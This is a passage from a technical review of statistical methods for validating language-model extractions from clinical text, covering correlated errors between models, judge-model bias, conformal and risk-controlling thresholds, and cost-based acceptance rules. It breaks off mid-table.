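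*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its similarity measure, CAPA, uses kappa's formula but defines observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as the pair being compared. Both studies predate the strongest models of 2026, but the trend suggests that better models will share more of their remaining errors.

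Correlation is only part of the problem, since two accurate models have few errors to share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

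If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims pass both models. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors, about the value measured for the text answers of 15 open models, doubles this to 8%. If each model accepts only 10% of false claims, the same correlation gives 3.3%, which is still lower than the 4% for the weaker pair with independent errors. A more accurate validator can therefore be a better choice than one that differs more from the first model.

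Their comparison of model families supports this. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to classify claims as true or false. With a second type of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

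Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to deciding whether a report supports an extraction. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth, given an average correlation φ between their errors, is

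effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/4.13). The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, but Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall.

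A different type of validator may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a model built specifically for such judgements. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper lists literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training as possible causes, but its data cannot show which are responsible.

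Clinical evidence is thinner and more mixed. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, at least one human reviewer also erred on four of the eight cases that a model got wrong, so hard notes can mislead readers with no shared training. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, five models were either all correct or all wrong on 139 of 270 items. On the other 131, some were correct and some were wrong, so a second model might have exposed some errors. The models agreed on only 27% of the items about whether a drug suited the diagnosis, their lowest rate.

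### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles good models and should give them high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

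In medicine, the preference for answers from a judge's own model family varies between judges. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) had five models and six clinicians rate answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The odds of a higher rating were 1.66 times as high for answers from the judge's own family when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.23 times as high for GPT-5, and only 0.79 times as high for MedGemma. Clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians more strongly (2.65) than any model favoured its own family.

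Average agreement (kappa) was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. The two models in a pipeline can therefore agree on a verdict that clinicians would not share. On one criterion, the potential for demographic bias, nearly every judge model gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians disagreed among themselves.

### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro side by side

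A pipeline can also run two extractors and treat their agreement as the check. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tried this on eight published studies of young patients who had repeat surgery on a knee ligament. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 48 fields per study without access to the other's output. Two medical students and an orthopaedic resident prepared the reference answers, and the resident graded the 384 pairs of extractions:

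| | Gemini correct | Gemini partly correct | Gemini wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT correct | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT partly correct | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT wrong | 9 | 1 | 15 |

The researchers report as their main result that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but their counts add up to 339 (88.3%), both in this table and in their breakdown by type of field. Either figure is useful only to someone who already knows which model is right in each field.

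GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini 3 Pro in 21. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 1.4 fields (25 × 21/384). Both were wrong in 15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 between their errors. Six of the 15 came from a single paper, so something about that paper probably misled both models. Mistakes in the reference answers would also make both models look wrong in the same fields.

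Agreement between the models provided some evidence of correctness. The models received the same grade in 358 fields, and both were wrong in 4.2% of these, while GPT-5.2 was wrong in 6.5% of all fields. But a reviewer who checked only the 26 fields with different grades would have seen just 10 of GPT-5.2's 25 errors. Both models were wrong in the other 15 fields, so comparing their answers would reveal these errors only where the wrong answers differed, and the study does not report how often they did. In another 28 fields, both models gave incomplete answers, typically because a range or a percentage was missing.

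Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), in *From API to Action*, found that average agreement between models can be close to average accuracy even when the models share an important error. Four models from 2025 extracted details of brain stimulation from 67 registered trials in Parkinson's disease. For the part of the brain stimulated, average agreement was 97.0% and average accuracy was 95.5%, counting synonyms as matches. All four models recorded one trial as non-invasive, although it included electrodes implanted in the brain. Each model quoted the sentence that named the implant, so the quotation would also have received a high grounding score.

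### When a judge's verdicts become the labels

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes use a judge model to mark extractions right or wrong, as Shrestha and Kim did with GPT-5-mini for drug labels. If developers then calibrate confidence scores on those verdicts, the scores will satisfy

P(judge approves | score = p) = p

which is not the same as P(correct | score = p) = p. Suppose 100 extractions have a score of 0.95 and the judge approves 95 of them. If 8 of the approved extractions are errors that the judge shares with the extractor, and 2 of the 5 it rejected are right, only 89 are correct. An ECE computed from the same verdicts would still be zero, because the judge's mistakes are in the labels as well. If the validator resembles the judge, its AUROC will look too good for the same reason, since both will approve the same errors.

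A judge model's assessments can differ greatly from an expert's. In the Veterans Affairs study, the extractor scored better against the judge model's labels than against the psychologist's. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* reports that, for German clinical text, replacing the expert panel with an open judge model changed 57.2% of the ratings, and the model missed 10% of the errors that clinicians considered major or critical. The judges disagreed most with the experts where the experts were unanimous, so ambiguity in the text is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

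Shared errors are a much smaller problem if the judge receives an expert's answer to compare with. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) used Gemini to grade data extracted from clinical trials in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*. Gemini received only the extracted value and the human reference, and judged whether they meant the same thing. Since it did not receive the paper, it could not repeat the extractor's misreading, though it could still misjudge a paraphrase.

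### Correcting the judge with expert labels

A small expert-labelled sample can correct the accuracy that a judge reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists apply to imperfect diagnostic tests:

true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of all extractions that the judge accepts, q₁ is the share of correct extractions it accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong extractions it rejects. The values of q₁ and q₀ come from the expert labels.

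In the opening example, the weaker validator accepts 925 of 1,000 extractions, so p is 0.925. With q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.70, the formula gives 0.225/0.25 = 0.90, which is the true accuracy. If the developers had taken q₀ = 0.30 from a test on planted errors, the formula would give 0.625/0.65 = 0.96, which is further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected 0.925.

The formula is also imprecise when the judge is weak, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies sampling error by four. If experts label 500 random extractions and find about 50 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected accuracy is roughly ±9 percentage points, compared with about ±2.6 from the experts' labels alone.

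Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that another method, PPI++, copes better with weak judges. It starts from the experts' figure and adjusts it:

estimate = expert accuracy in the sample + λ × (judge's acceptance rate overall − its rate in the sample)

The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the experts' more closely. With 500 expert labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the validator that rejects 30% of errors would add about as much precision as 44 more expert labels, and the one that rejects 70% would add about as much as 300 more.

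The formula that Lee and colleagues use remains valid when the share of correct extractions changes, provided that q₀ and q₁ stay the same. But q₀ and q₁ can change with the extractor. On biology questions, Fiedler measured q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, it was 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, from another developer, showed a similar gap (0.09 and 0.38), so the similarity between the two Gemma models does not fully explain it. A hospital therefore needs to label a sample of output from the extractor it uses. The sample must include accepted extractions, because they contain the shared errors.

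Both methods correct an average but leave individual scores unchanged. Developers can calibrate the scores by fitting a standard recalibration method directly to the expert labels.

### What an imperfect check still removes

A validator can be useful even if its errors are not independent of the extractor's. The extractions it accepts are more accurate than the full set whenever it accepts a larger share of right extractions than of wrong ones. Even the weaker validator in the opening example meets this condition. It rejects 75 extractions, of which 30 are wrong, while a random 75 would include only seven or eight errors.

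*Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) reports such gains outside medicine. A grading model received the document, the extractor's instructions and the extracted values, and corrected any it judged wrong. Its values matched the reference 80.5% of the time, against 73.3% for the extractor's. On difficult cases, the figures were 76.6% and 61.1%. Even a second call to the same model may help. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but do correct the same errors when a prompt presents them as someone else's.

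A validator can raise accuracy overall but lower it for a particular field. If both models misunderstand a local coding rule, the validator may accept every wrong extraction in that field while still rejecting 5% of the right ones. Accuracy among accepted extractions would then fall from 90% to 89.5%. A hospital can also lose the benefit of validation if it relaxes its other checks because a test with planted errors overestimated how many errors the validator rejects. If the hospital expects the validator to reject 70% of errors but it rejects only 30%, every 1,000 accepted extractions will contain 76 errors instead of the expected 34.

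## Acceptance thresholds and promised error rates

A confidence score affects a record only through the acceptance threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of accepted extractions that are wrong, but sends more extractions to reviewers. A threshold that kept errors low in a labelled sample is easy to find, but promising that errors will stay low in later extractions takes many more labels and relies on assumptions that often fail for clinical text.

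### Choosing a threshold by hand

Suppose an expert has marked ten extractions right or wrong. Each row of this invented example shows what would happen if the hospital set its threshold at that row's score:

| Score | Expert's label | Extractions accepted | Errors accepted | Observed FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | wrong | 3 | 1 | 33% |
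| 0.96 | right | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.95 | right | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.90 | right | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.85 | right | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.70 | right | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 10 | 3 | 30% |

If the hospital will tolerate an FDR of 15%, the lowest threshold that qualifies is 0.85, which accepts seven of the ten extractions and leaves three for a reviewer. If the hospital wants 10%, the threshold has to rise to 0.98, which leaves eight for the reviewer. Thresholds from 0.85 to 0.97 all miss the 10% target because they accept the wrong extraction scored 0.97 and at most six others. Raising the threshold can also increase the FDR, which is 14% at 0.85 but 33% at 0.97.

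One error in seven is also very weak evidence. If the true error rate were 52%, a sample of seven would contain at most one error about 5% of the time. Searching for a threshold also biases the estimated error rate somewhat downward, because it favours cut-offs where this sample happened to contain few errors.

### How many labels a promise needs

The cheapest case is a threshold fixed in advance and a sample of accepted extractions with no errors in it. If the true error rate is α, the chance of finding no errors among n independent extractions is (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below α, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

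n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% limit that gives 59 extractions, and for a 1% limit it gives 299. Each error in the sample raises the requirement:

| Errors in the sample | Needed to show below 5% | Needed to show below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

An extractor's error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If 2% of accepted extractions are wrong, a sample of 59 will be free of errors only 30% of the time.

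The counts apply to one claim about one group of extractions. A hospital that wants the 5% limit for each of 20 fields needs at least 20 × 59 = 1,180 labels. If it wants 95% confidence that all 20 claims are true together, a simple correction raises the minimum to 117 labels per field, or 2,340 in total.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction methods use labelled examples, called the calibration set, to set thresholds that bound an error rate, without requiring calibrated scores. Their main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from one stream of reports are exchangeable, but reports from January and June are not if the hospital changed its template in April. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that grouping or change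 over time often breaks this assumption in real data.

The method usually produces a set of possible answers instead of a decision to accept. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), for example, the guarantee is that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, on average. A developer can apply the same reasoning to an acceptance threshold. Take nine extractions that an expert has marked correct and set the threshold at the lowest of their scores. If the next correct extraction is exchangeable with these nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of scoring lowest, and at least a 90% chance of acceptance:

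P(accepted | correct) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds however badly calibrated the scores are, but it limits only the share of correct extractions that go to a reviewer. A hospital usually cares about the share of accepted extractions that are wrong, which the guarantee does not limit.

### Putting a limit on accepted errors

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, set out what a stronger promise requires. Their guarantee has two numbers, a limit α on the error rate and a chance δ that the promise fails:

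P(true error rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The calibration examples must be independent draws from the same source as the new ones. The error rate must move in one direction as the threshold moves. And the method must compare the target with an upper confidence bound, not with the rate observed in the sample. The simplest such bound adds a margin to the observed rate:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05 and 500 examples, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so even a sample without errors could not support a 5% limit. Bates and colleagues give this formula only as an illustration. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, they recommend the exact binomial calculation, which produced the 59 and 299 above. To support a 5% limit, the exact calculation requires 59 extractions without an error, while the simple formula requires 600.

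FDR does not meet the second condition, as the ten extractions show. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which extends conformal prediction to other error rates, proves that its method can miss the target by an arbitrary amount when the error measure can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. One workaround is to count accepted errors as a share of all extractions, because raising the threshold can never add an accepted error. However, the error rate among accepted extractions can then be higher than the promised rate. If accepted errors are at most 2% of all extractions and the pipeline accepts only a fifth of those extractions, up to 10% of the accepted ones may be wrong.

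Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, calculates how far the average error rate can exceed the target if a developer simply picks the lowest threshold that meets it:

excess ≤ 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one example is removed, and E[K] is its average. In the hand-worked example with a 15% target, removing the top extraction moves the threshold five places, from 0.85 to 0.98. With 499 calibration examples, a 10% target and an average K of 5, the true error rate could average 11.8%. K tends to be small when the score ranks errors well, so a poor score weakens the promised error rate and also gives reviewers more work.

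Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by testing thresholds one at a time. For each threshold, the program supposes that the true error rate is above the target and calculates how surprising the sample would then be. If k of n accepted extractions are wrong,

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k)

The program starts at the strictest threshold and works down, stopping at the first p-value above δ. Because the order is fixed beforehand, no further correction for multiple tests is necessary. This invented example has a 10% target and δ = 0.05:

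| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed FDR | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0.005 | passes |
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 0.02 | passes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 0.03 | passes |
| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 0.32 | fails |

The program selects a threshold of 0.90. A developer who looked only at the observed error rate would have chosen 0.80, where 9% of the sample was wrong and the true error rate could easily be above 10%.

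### Drug labels and radiology reports

Shrestha and Kim tried two of these guarantees on the 1,000 drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports described earlier. GPT-4.1 processed both, while Llama 4 Maverick processed only the reports. The labels yielded 110,664 extractions from eight sections, and each counted as correct only if GPT-5-mini gave it the top grade of 3. For each category, they used 70% of the extractions for calibration and 30% for testing.

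The confidence score was the geometric mean of an extraction's token probabilities, p̂. Since most values were close to 1, the researchers converted them to log-odds:

logit(p̂) = ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂))

This spreads out the top of the scale. A score of 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2.

GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on the drug labels and overconfident on the radiology reports. Shrestha and Kim attribute the reversal to the documents. Labels follow a standard format, while radiology reports are terse and full of hedges, and the model may record a finding that "cannot be excluded" as definitely present. This is plausible, but the difference in accuracy could by itself produce much of the reversal. On the labels, 97.7% of extractions were correct, so the average score had little room to be too high. The only label section with clear overconfidence was use in children, where only 74.3%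 were correct. On the X-ray reports, about 83% of GPT-4.1's definite findings were correct, so scores near 1 were bound to be too high. The two tasks also had different graders, a language model for the labels and physicians for the reports.

### A guarantee that lets errors through

The version that Shrestha and Kim published as a book chapter in July 2026 uses the conformal guarantee for correct extractions. The program computes s = −logit(p̂) for the n calibration extractions in a category, sorts the values from low to high, and accepts new extractions with s no higher than

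τ = the value in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.10, the aim is to keep at least 90% of correct extractions. The method came close to that on the test data while rejecting 9% to 13% of extractions.

Those rejection rates are low largely because of how the threshold is set. If right and wrong extractions have similar scores, a threshold that rejects 10% of the right ones will reject about 10% of everything. In the X-ray reports, only 30.5% of GPT-4.1's uncertain findings were correct, but the method rejected just 13.4% of all the uncertain findings. Even if every rejected finding was wrong, about 65% of the accepted ones were wrong too. The guarantee can still hold in such a category, because it doesn't limit the share of accepted findings that are wrong.

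### Aiming at the error rate directly

A longer preprint of the same study aims at FDR. For each category c, it looks for the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate in the calibration set meets the target:

FDR_c(t) = wrong extractions with score ≥ t / all extractions with score ≥ t

τ_c = lowest t for which FDR_c(t) ≤ α

With a 10% target on the radiology reports, the method rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions overall and 19.6% of Llama's. With a separate threshold for each category, the results were:

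| | GPT-4.1 correct before filtering | GPT-4.1 rejected | Llama correct before filtering | Llama rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 83.4% | 57.3% | 86.5% | 41.4% |
| Definitely present findings | 82.7% | 52.1% | 90.5% | 0.2% |
| Definitely absent findings | 83.3% | 62.6% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Uncertain findings | 30.5% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |

Shrestha and Kim note that the two models had similar F1 and attribute the gap in rejections to how well each model's scores separate right findings from wrong ones. But part of the gap arose simply because fewer than 10% of Llama's definite findings were wrong before filtering, so the method had almost nothing to remove. Llama's F1 was still similar to the other model's because it missed more findings, which lowers F1 but doesn't affect FDR.

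Poor discrimination clearly hurt GPT-4.1, though. If its score had ranked every correct extraction above every wrong one, the pipeline could have accepted 92% of its definitely present findings at a 10% error target (0.827/0.9), but it accepted 48%. For uncertain findings, the pipeline could have accepted 34% from GPT-4.1 and 49% from Llama with a perfect score, but it accepted none from either model.

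The amount rejected also changes abruptly with the target, so a hospital that tightens its target slightly may multiply its reviewers' workload. Suppose 9.5% of the extractions in a category are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the scores. A 10% target then allows every extraction to be accepted, and a 9% target allows none, because no threshold lowers the error rate. Llama's "definitely present" findings were close to this situation, with 9.5% wrong and almost none rejected at the 10% target. At 5%, neither model could meet the target. Errors were common even among the highest scores. GPT-4.1's threshold for "definitely absent" findings was 13.12 in log-odds, a score of about 0.999998.

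A single threshold for all categories can hide a high error rate in one of them. Overall, 2.3% of the drug-label extractions were wrong, so a single threshold can accept all of them and still meet a 5% error target, even though about a quarter of those from the section on use in children were wrong. When Shrestha and Kim set a separate threshold for each section, they had to reject between 41% and 100% of extractions in three of the eight sections.

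### Whether the promise held

Shrestha and Kim describe their FDR guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their own test results miss the target. On the radiology reports, the precision of accepted extractions at the 10% target was 0.876 for GPT-4.1 and 0.870 for Llama, so about 12% and 13% of them were wrong. On the drug-interactions section of the labels, precision was 0.948, which put the error rate at 5.2%, slightly above the 5% target.

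The missing safety margin is probably the main reason. The method compares the target with the error rate observed in the calibration set, whereas Bates and colleagues compare it with an upper confidence bound on the error rate. If the observed rate is just under 10%, the true rate is about as likely to be above 10% as below it. Searching for the lowest qualifying threshold makes a miss even more likely. Because FDR can rise and fall as the threshold increases, a chance run of correct extractions may bring the observed rate under the target at a threshold where the true rate is above it. *Learn then Test* would have addressed both problems but accepted fewer extractions.

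A third weakness is that extractions from the same report are not independent, because a confusing report can produce several errors at once. The researchers divided the data by extraction, not by report, so most reports probably contributed to both the calibration set and the test set, which makes the two sets more alike. A hospital would apply the threshold to new reports, where the error rate could be further from the target. The physicians' annotations of the 100 reports also contained only 88 uncertain findings, too few to certify a low error rate in that category unless the extractor made almost no mistakes.

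### Errors that cluster in documents

In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) measured the effect of clustering outside medicine. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 shop receipts, and 49.0% of the values were correct. Gurram randomly split the receipts into calibration and test halves 40 times, keeping each receipt's fields together.

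Statisticians describe clustering by the design effect, the factor by which it reduces the information in a sample:

effective sample size = n / design effect

The design effect was between 1.84 and 2.45 across the receipts and two collections of forms. At a design effect of 2, a 5% limit requires 118 error-free extractions instead of 59.

A common rule adds one imaginary error to the sample and picks the lowest threshold for which

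(1 + errors accepted) / (1 + extractions accepted) ≤ α

In the hand-worked example, one error in seven becomes 2/8, or 25%, and no threshold meets a 15% target. On a subset of 6,901 receipt fields, this rule gave an average error rate of 10.5% against a 10% target and exceeded the target in half of the divisions. When Gurram trained a flexible scoring model and chose its threshold on the same fields, the average error rate was 12.7%, and 95% of the divisions exceeded the target. Using separate receipts for the two steps lowered the average to 9.2%.

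Tied scores caused a different failure. One of the signals in the score was accidentally zero for every field, which left only 257 distinct scores. A threshold has to accept or reject tied extractions together, and the smallest group it could accept contained 245 fields, 11.4% of them wrong. No threshold could meet the target error rate. Stated confidence can cause the same problem because it often takes only a few values.

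For all 13,859 fields, Gurram compared promises of increasing strength with a 10% target:

| Promise | Fields accepted | Accepted fields that were wrong | Divisions above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error rate is at most 10% on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 of 40 |
| 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
| 90% confidence, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 |
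| 90% confidence, if receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |

The top row uses a better scoring model than the others, so not all of the drop in accepted fields comes from the stronger promise. Still, the actual error rate in that row was above the target nearly half of the time, so an average guarantee offers little to a hospital that has only one calibration set. The method in the bottom row makes the most realistic assumption, but it accepted no fields in 19 of the 40 divisions. It also limits the average error rate per receipt, which can differ from the share of all accepted fields that are wrong.

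Three people then checked 149 accepted fields from a variant of the top-row method and found 2 errors (1.3%), far below the 9.7% measured with automatic labels. Gurram attributes the gap to overly strict automatic labels, since 21% of the receipt values marked wrong were correct. Removing 21% of the errors would lower 9.7% only to about 7.7%, so mislabelling can explain the whole gap only if it was much more common among the accepted fields. The strict labels made the threshold too cautious here, while labels from a lenient judge model would make it too permissive.

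Gurram's results also show that setting a separate threshold for each category can raise or lower the share of values accepted. Grouping the receipt fields by how well each value matched a place in the text raised the share from 9.1% to 17.1%, under the promise in the second row. On a set of forms where 67.6% of values were correct, the same grouping lowered it from 28.0% to 14.9%. Splitting a small calibration set leaves too few labels in each group. If a hospital has enough labels to train a better scoring model, giving that model the field's name can work better than dividing the data.

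### Review load depends on the score

A valid threshold limits errors in the record even when the score is poor, but then nearly everything goes to people for review. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a study outside medicine, tested a method that accepts or withholds a judge model's verdicts. Averaged over 100 random divisions of the data, the FDR was at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, model and dataset, for smaller and larger judges alike. Random divisions of one dataset satisfy exchangeability by design, so these results confirm the mathematics but don't show how well the method would work on new kinds of data.

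*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a better confidence score can save. The researchers, who work at the Singapore bank OCBC, tested *Learn then Test* on three public sets of invoices and advertising order forms. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the page images, and between 52% and 64% of the values they extracted were correct. The researchers compared the models' own signals (stated confidence and agreement over five runs) with a trained score that also used the text's legibility and position on the page, format rules, and agreement between the two models.

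| | Models' own signals | Trained score with both models |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.54–0.74 | 0.92–0.997 |
| Fields accepted at a 5% target | 0.0–1.5% | 28–68% |
| Fields accepted at a 10% target | 0.1–7.0% | 49–72% |
| Fields accepted at a 20% target | 0.2–18.1% | 67–84% |

With the models' own signals, at least 93% of fields would go to a reviewer at the 10% error target. The trained score cut that to between 28% and 51%. But position on the page contributed about half of the trained score's predictions, and a free-text clinical note has no standard place for a diagnosis, so a hospital would need other signals to get a similar gain. The bank's standard is also stricter than the targets in the table. Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved amount a critical error, while a 10% target allows one in ten accepted fields to be wrong.

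### Ten thousand visits, and data that change

*Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* (Kim, Foty and colleagues, 2025) is the largest clinical test of these methods, covering 10,000 visits to 898 medical practices across three record systems. One language model extracted medical facts from the notes, a judge model verified them, and conformal prediction set the thresholds. The researchers state that the method keeps the expected proportion of accepted but incorrect extractions below a chosen level. Shrestha and Kim later wrote that overconfidence in these records forced the thresholds close to the maximum.

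The range of practices makes this setting more realistic than 100 reports from one source, but it also makes the assumptions less likely to hold. Notes from one practice share templates and habits, so 10,000 visits provide less information than 10,000 independent ones would. The promised error rate is an expected proportion, averaged over many possible calibration sets and over all the practices together, so one practice with unusual notes could have a much higher error rate without breaking the promise. If the judge model's verdicts serve as the labels, the promise covers only errors that the judge detects.

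Statisticians have methods for grouped data. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) assumes that groups are exchangeable and that observations within each group are independent given the group's characteristics. For a hospital, a group could be a patient, a report or a practice. Subsampling, one of the approaches listed in *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026), is simpler. The hospital could draw one accepted extraction at random from each of 59 independently chosen reports, and if all 59 were correct, the 5% limit would hold with 95% confidence. That limit would apply to a random extraction from a random report, so a long report with many errors would count no more than a short one.

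Weighted conformal prediction handles some kinds of change by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. Suppose intensive-care notes made up 10% of the calibration set but make up 30% of the notes arriving now. Each labelled intensive-care note would count three times as much as before, and each of the others about 0.78 times. The hospital has to know or estimate how the mix has changed, and the method assumes that extractions from a given kind of note are as likely to be correct as before. If the hospital replaces the extractor or rewrites its prompt, that assumption fails, and reweighting the old labels can't show how often the new extractor is wrong.

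## Clinical decisions that rest on the scores

Whether a hospital can live with a 2% error rate depends on what it does with the facts. It may file an extraction in a patient's record, use it to choose patients for a trial or registry, feed it into a model that predicts risk, or base a treatment on it. False and missed entries harm different people in each case:

| Use | Harm from a false entry | Harm from a missed entry |
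|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | Later doctors copy a wrong diagnosis, which can follow the patient for years | A doctor who reads only the structured record prescribes without knowing about an allergy |
| Choosing trial patients | An ineligible patient could receive an unsuitable experimental drug | An eligible patient never hears about the trial |
| Building a registry | Researchers draw wrong conclusions, which affect future patients | The registry undercounts a disease or a side effect |
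| Risk model | A low-risk patient has needless tests, perhaps in place of someone who needs them | A high-risk patient ranks too low to get attention |
| Treatment | The patient receives treatment for a disease they don't have | A disease goes untreated |

Whether a false entry or a missed one does more harm also depends on how the data is used. If software only suggests trial candidates and staff confirm eligibility before enrolment, a false entry wastes a little staff time, but a missed one can keep a patient out of the trial because nobody checks the people the software didn't suggest. The Veterans Affairs researchers judged false entries to be worse for addiction diagnoses and designed their rules to avoid them.

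### When to accept without review

The costs of errors and reviews determine the best acceptance threshold. Let p be the chance that an extraction is correct, L the cost of an undetected error and c the cost of a review. Accepting the extraction costs (1 − p) × L on average. Reviewing it costs c, if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Acceptance is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < c, or p > 1 − c/L

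If an undetected error costs the hospital as much as 50 reviews, the ratio of review cost to error cost (c/L) is 0.02, so the hospital should accept without review only extractions with more than a 98% chance of being correct.

The score can stand in for p only if it is calibrated. Suppose 100 extractions each have a score of 0.99. If one is wrong, as the score implies, accepting them all gives a loss of 50 review-units and reviewing them all gives a loss of 100, so accepting is better. If six are wrong, accepting them all gives a loss of 6 × 50 = 300 review-units, so reviewing them would have been better. The pipeline would still accept them, because 0.99 is above the threshold.

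Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence. If 100 extractions each score 0.95 but 99 are correct, the hospital spends 100 units reviewing them, when accepting them all would have cost 50. Underconfidence wastes at most one unit per extraction, while each undetected error costs 50. This supports the view of Abumelha and colleagues that underconfidence is safer, at least while the hospital has enough reviewers.

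The cost rule applies to each extraction, whereas a false discovery rate is an average over all accepted extractions. Suppose half of the accepted extractions have a 99.5% chance of being correct and the other half 96.5%. The overall error rate is 2%, but for every 100 extractions in the weaker half, accepting them has an expected cost of 175 units, while reviewing them would cost 100. A pipeline can therefore keep its error rate at or below 2% and still accept many extractions that it should have sent to a reviewer.

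Projects with hundreds of thousands of notes often have no reviewers to spare, so the alternative to accepting a finding is to leave it out. If a false entry costs F and a missed one costs M, entering the finding is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 0.90 when a false entry is nine times as harmful as a missed one, and 0.10 when the ratio is reversed. The lower threshold may suit a search for trial candidates whom staff will check later.

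### Why one threshold cannot serve every field

The cost of an error differs between fields, so the threshold should too. These costs are invented:

| Field and use | Cost of an undetected error, in reviews | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking status, for a registry count | 5 | 0.80 |
| Tumour size, for trial screening | 20 | 0.95 |
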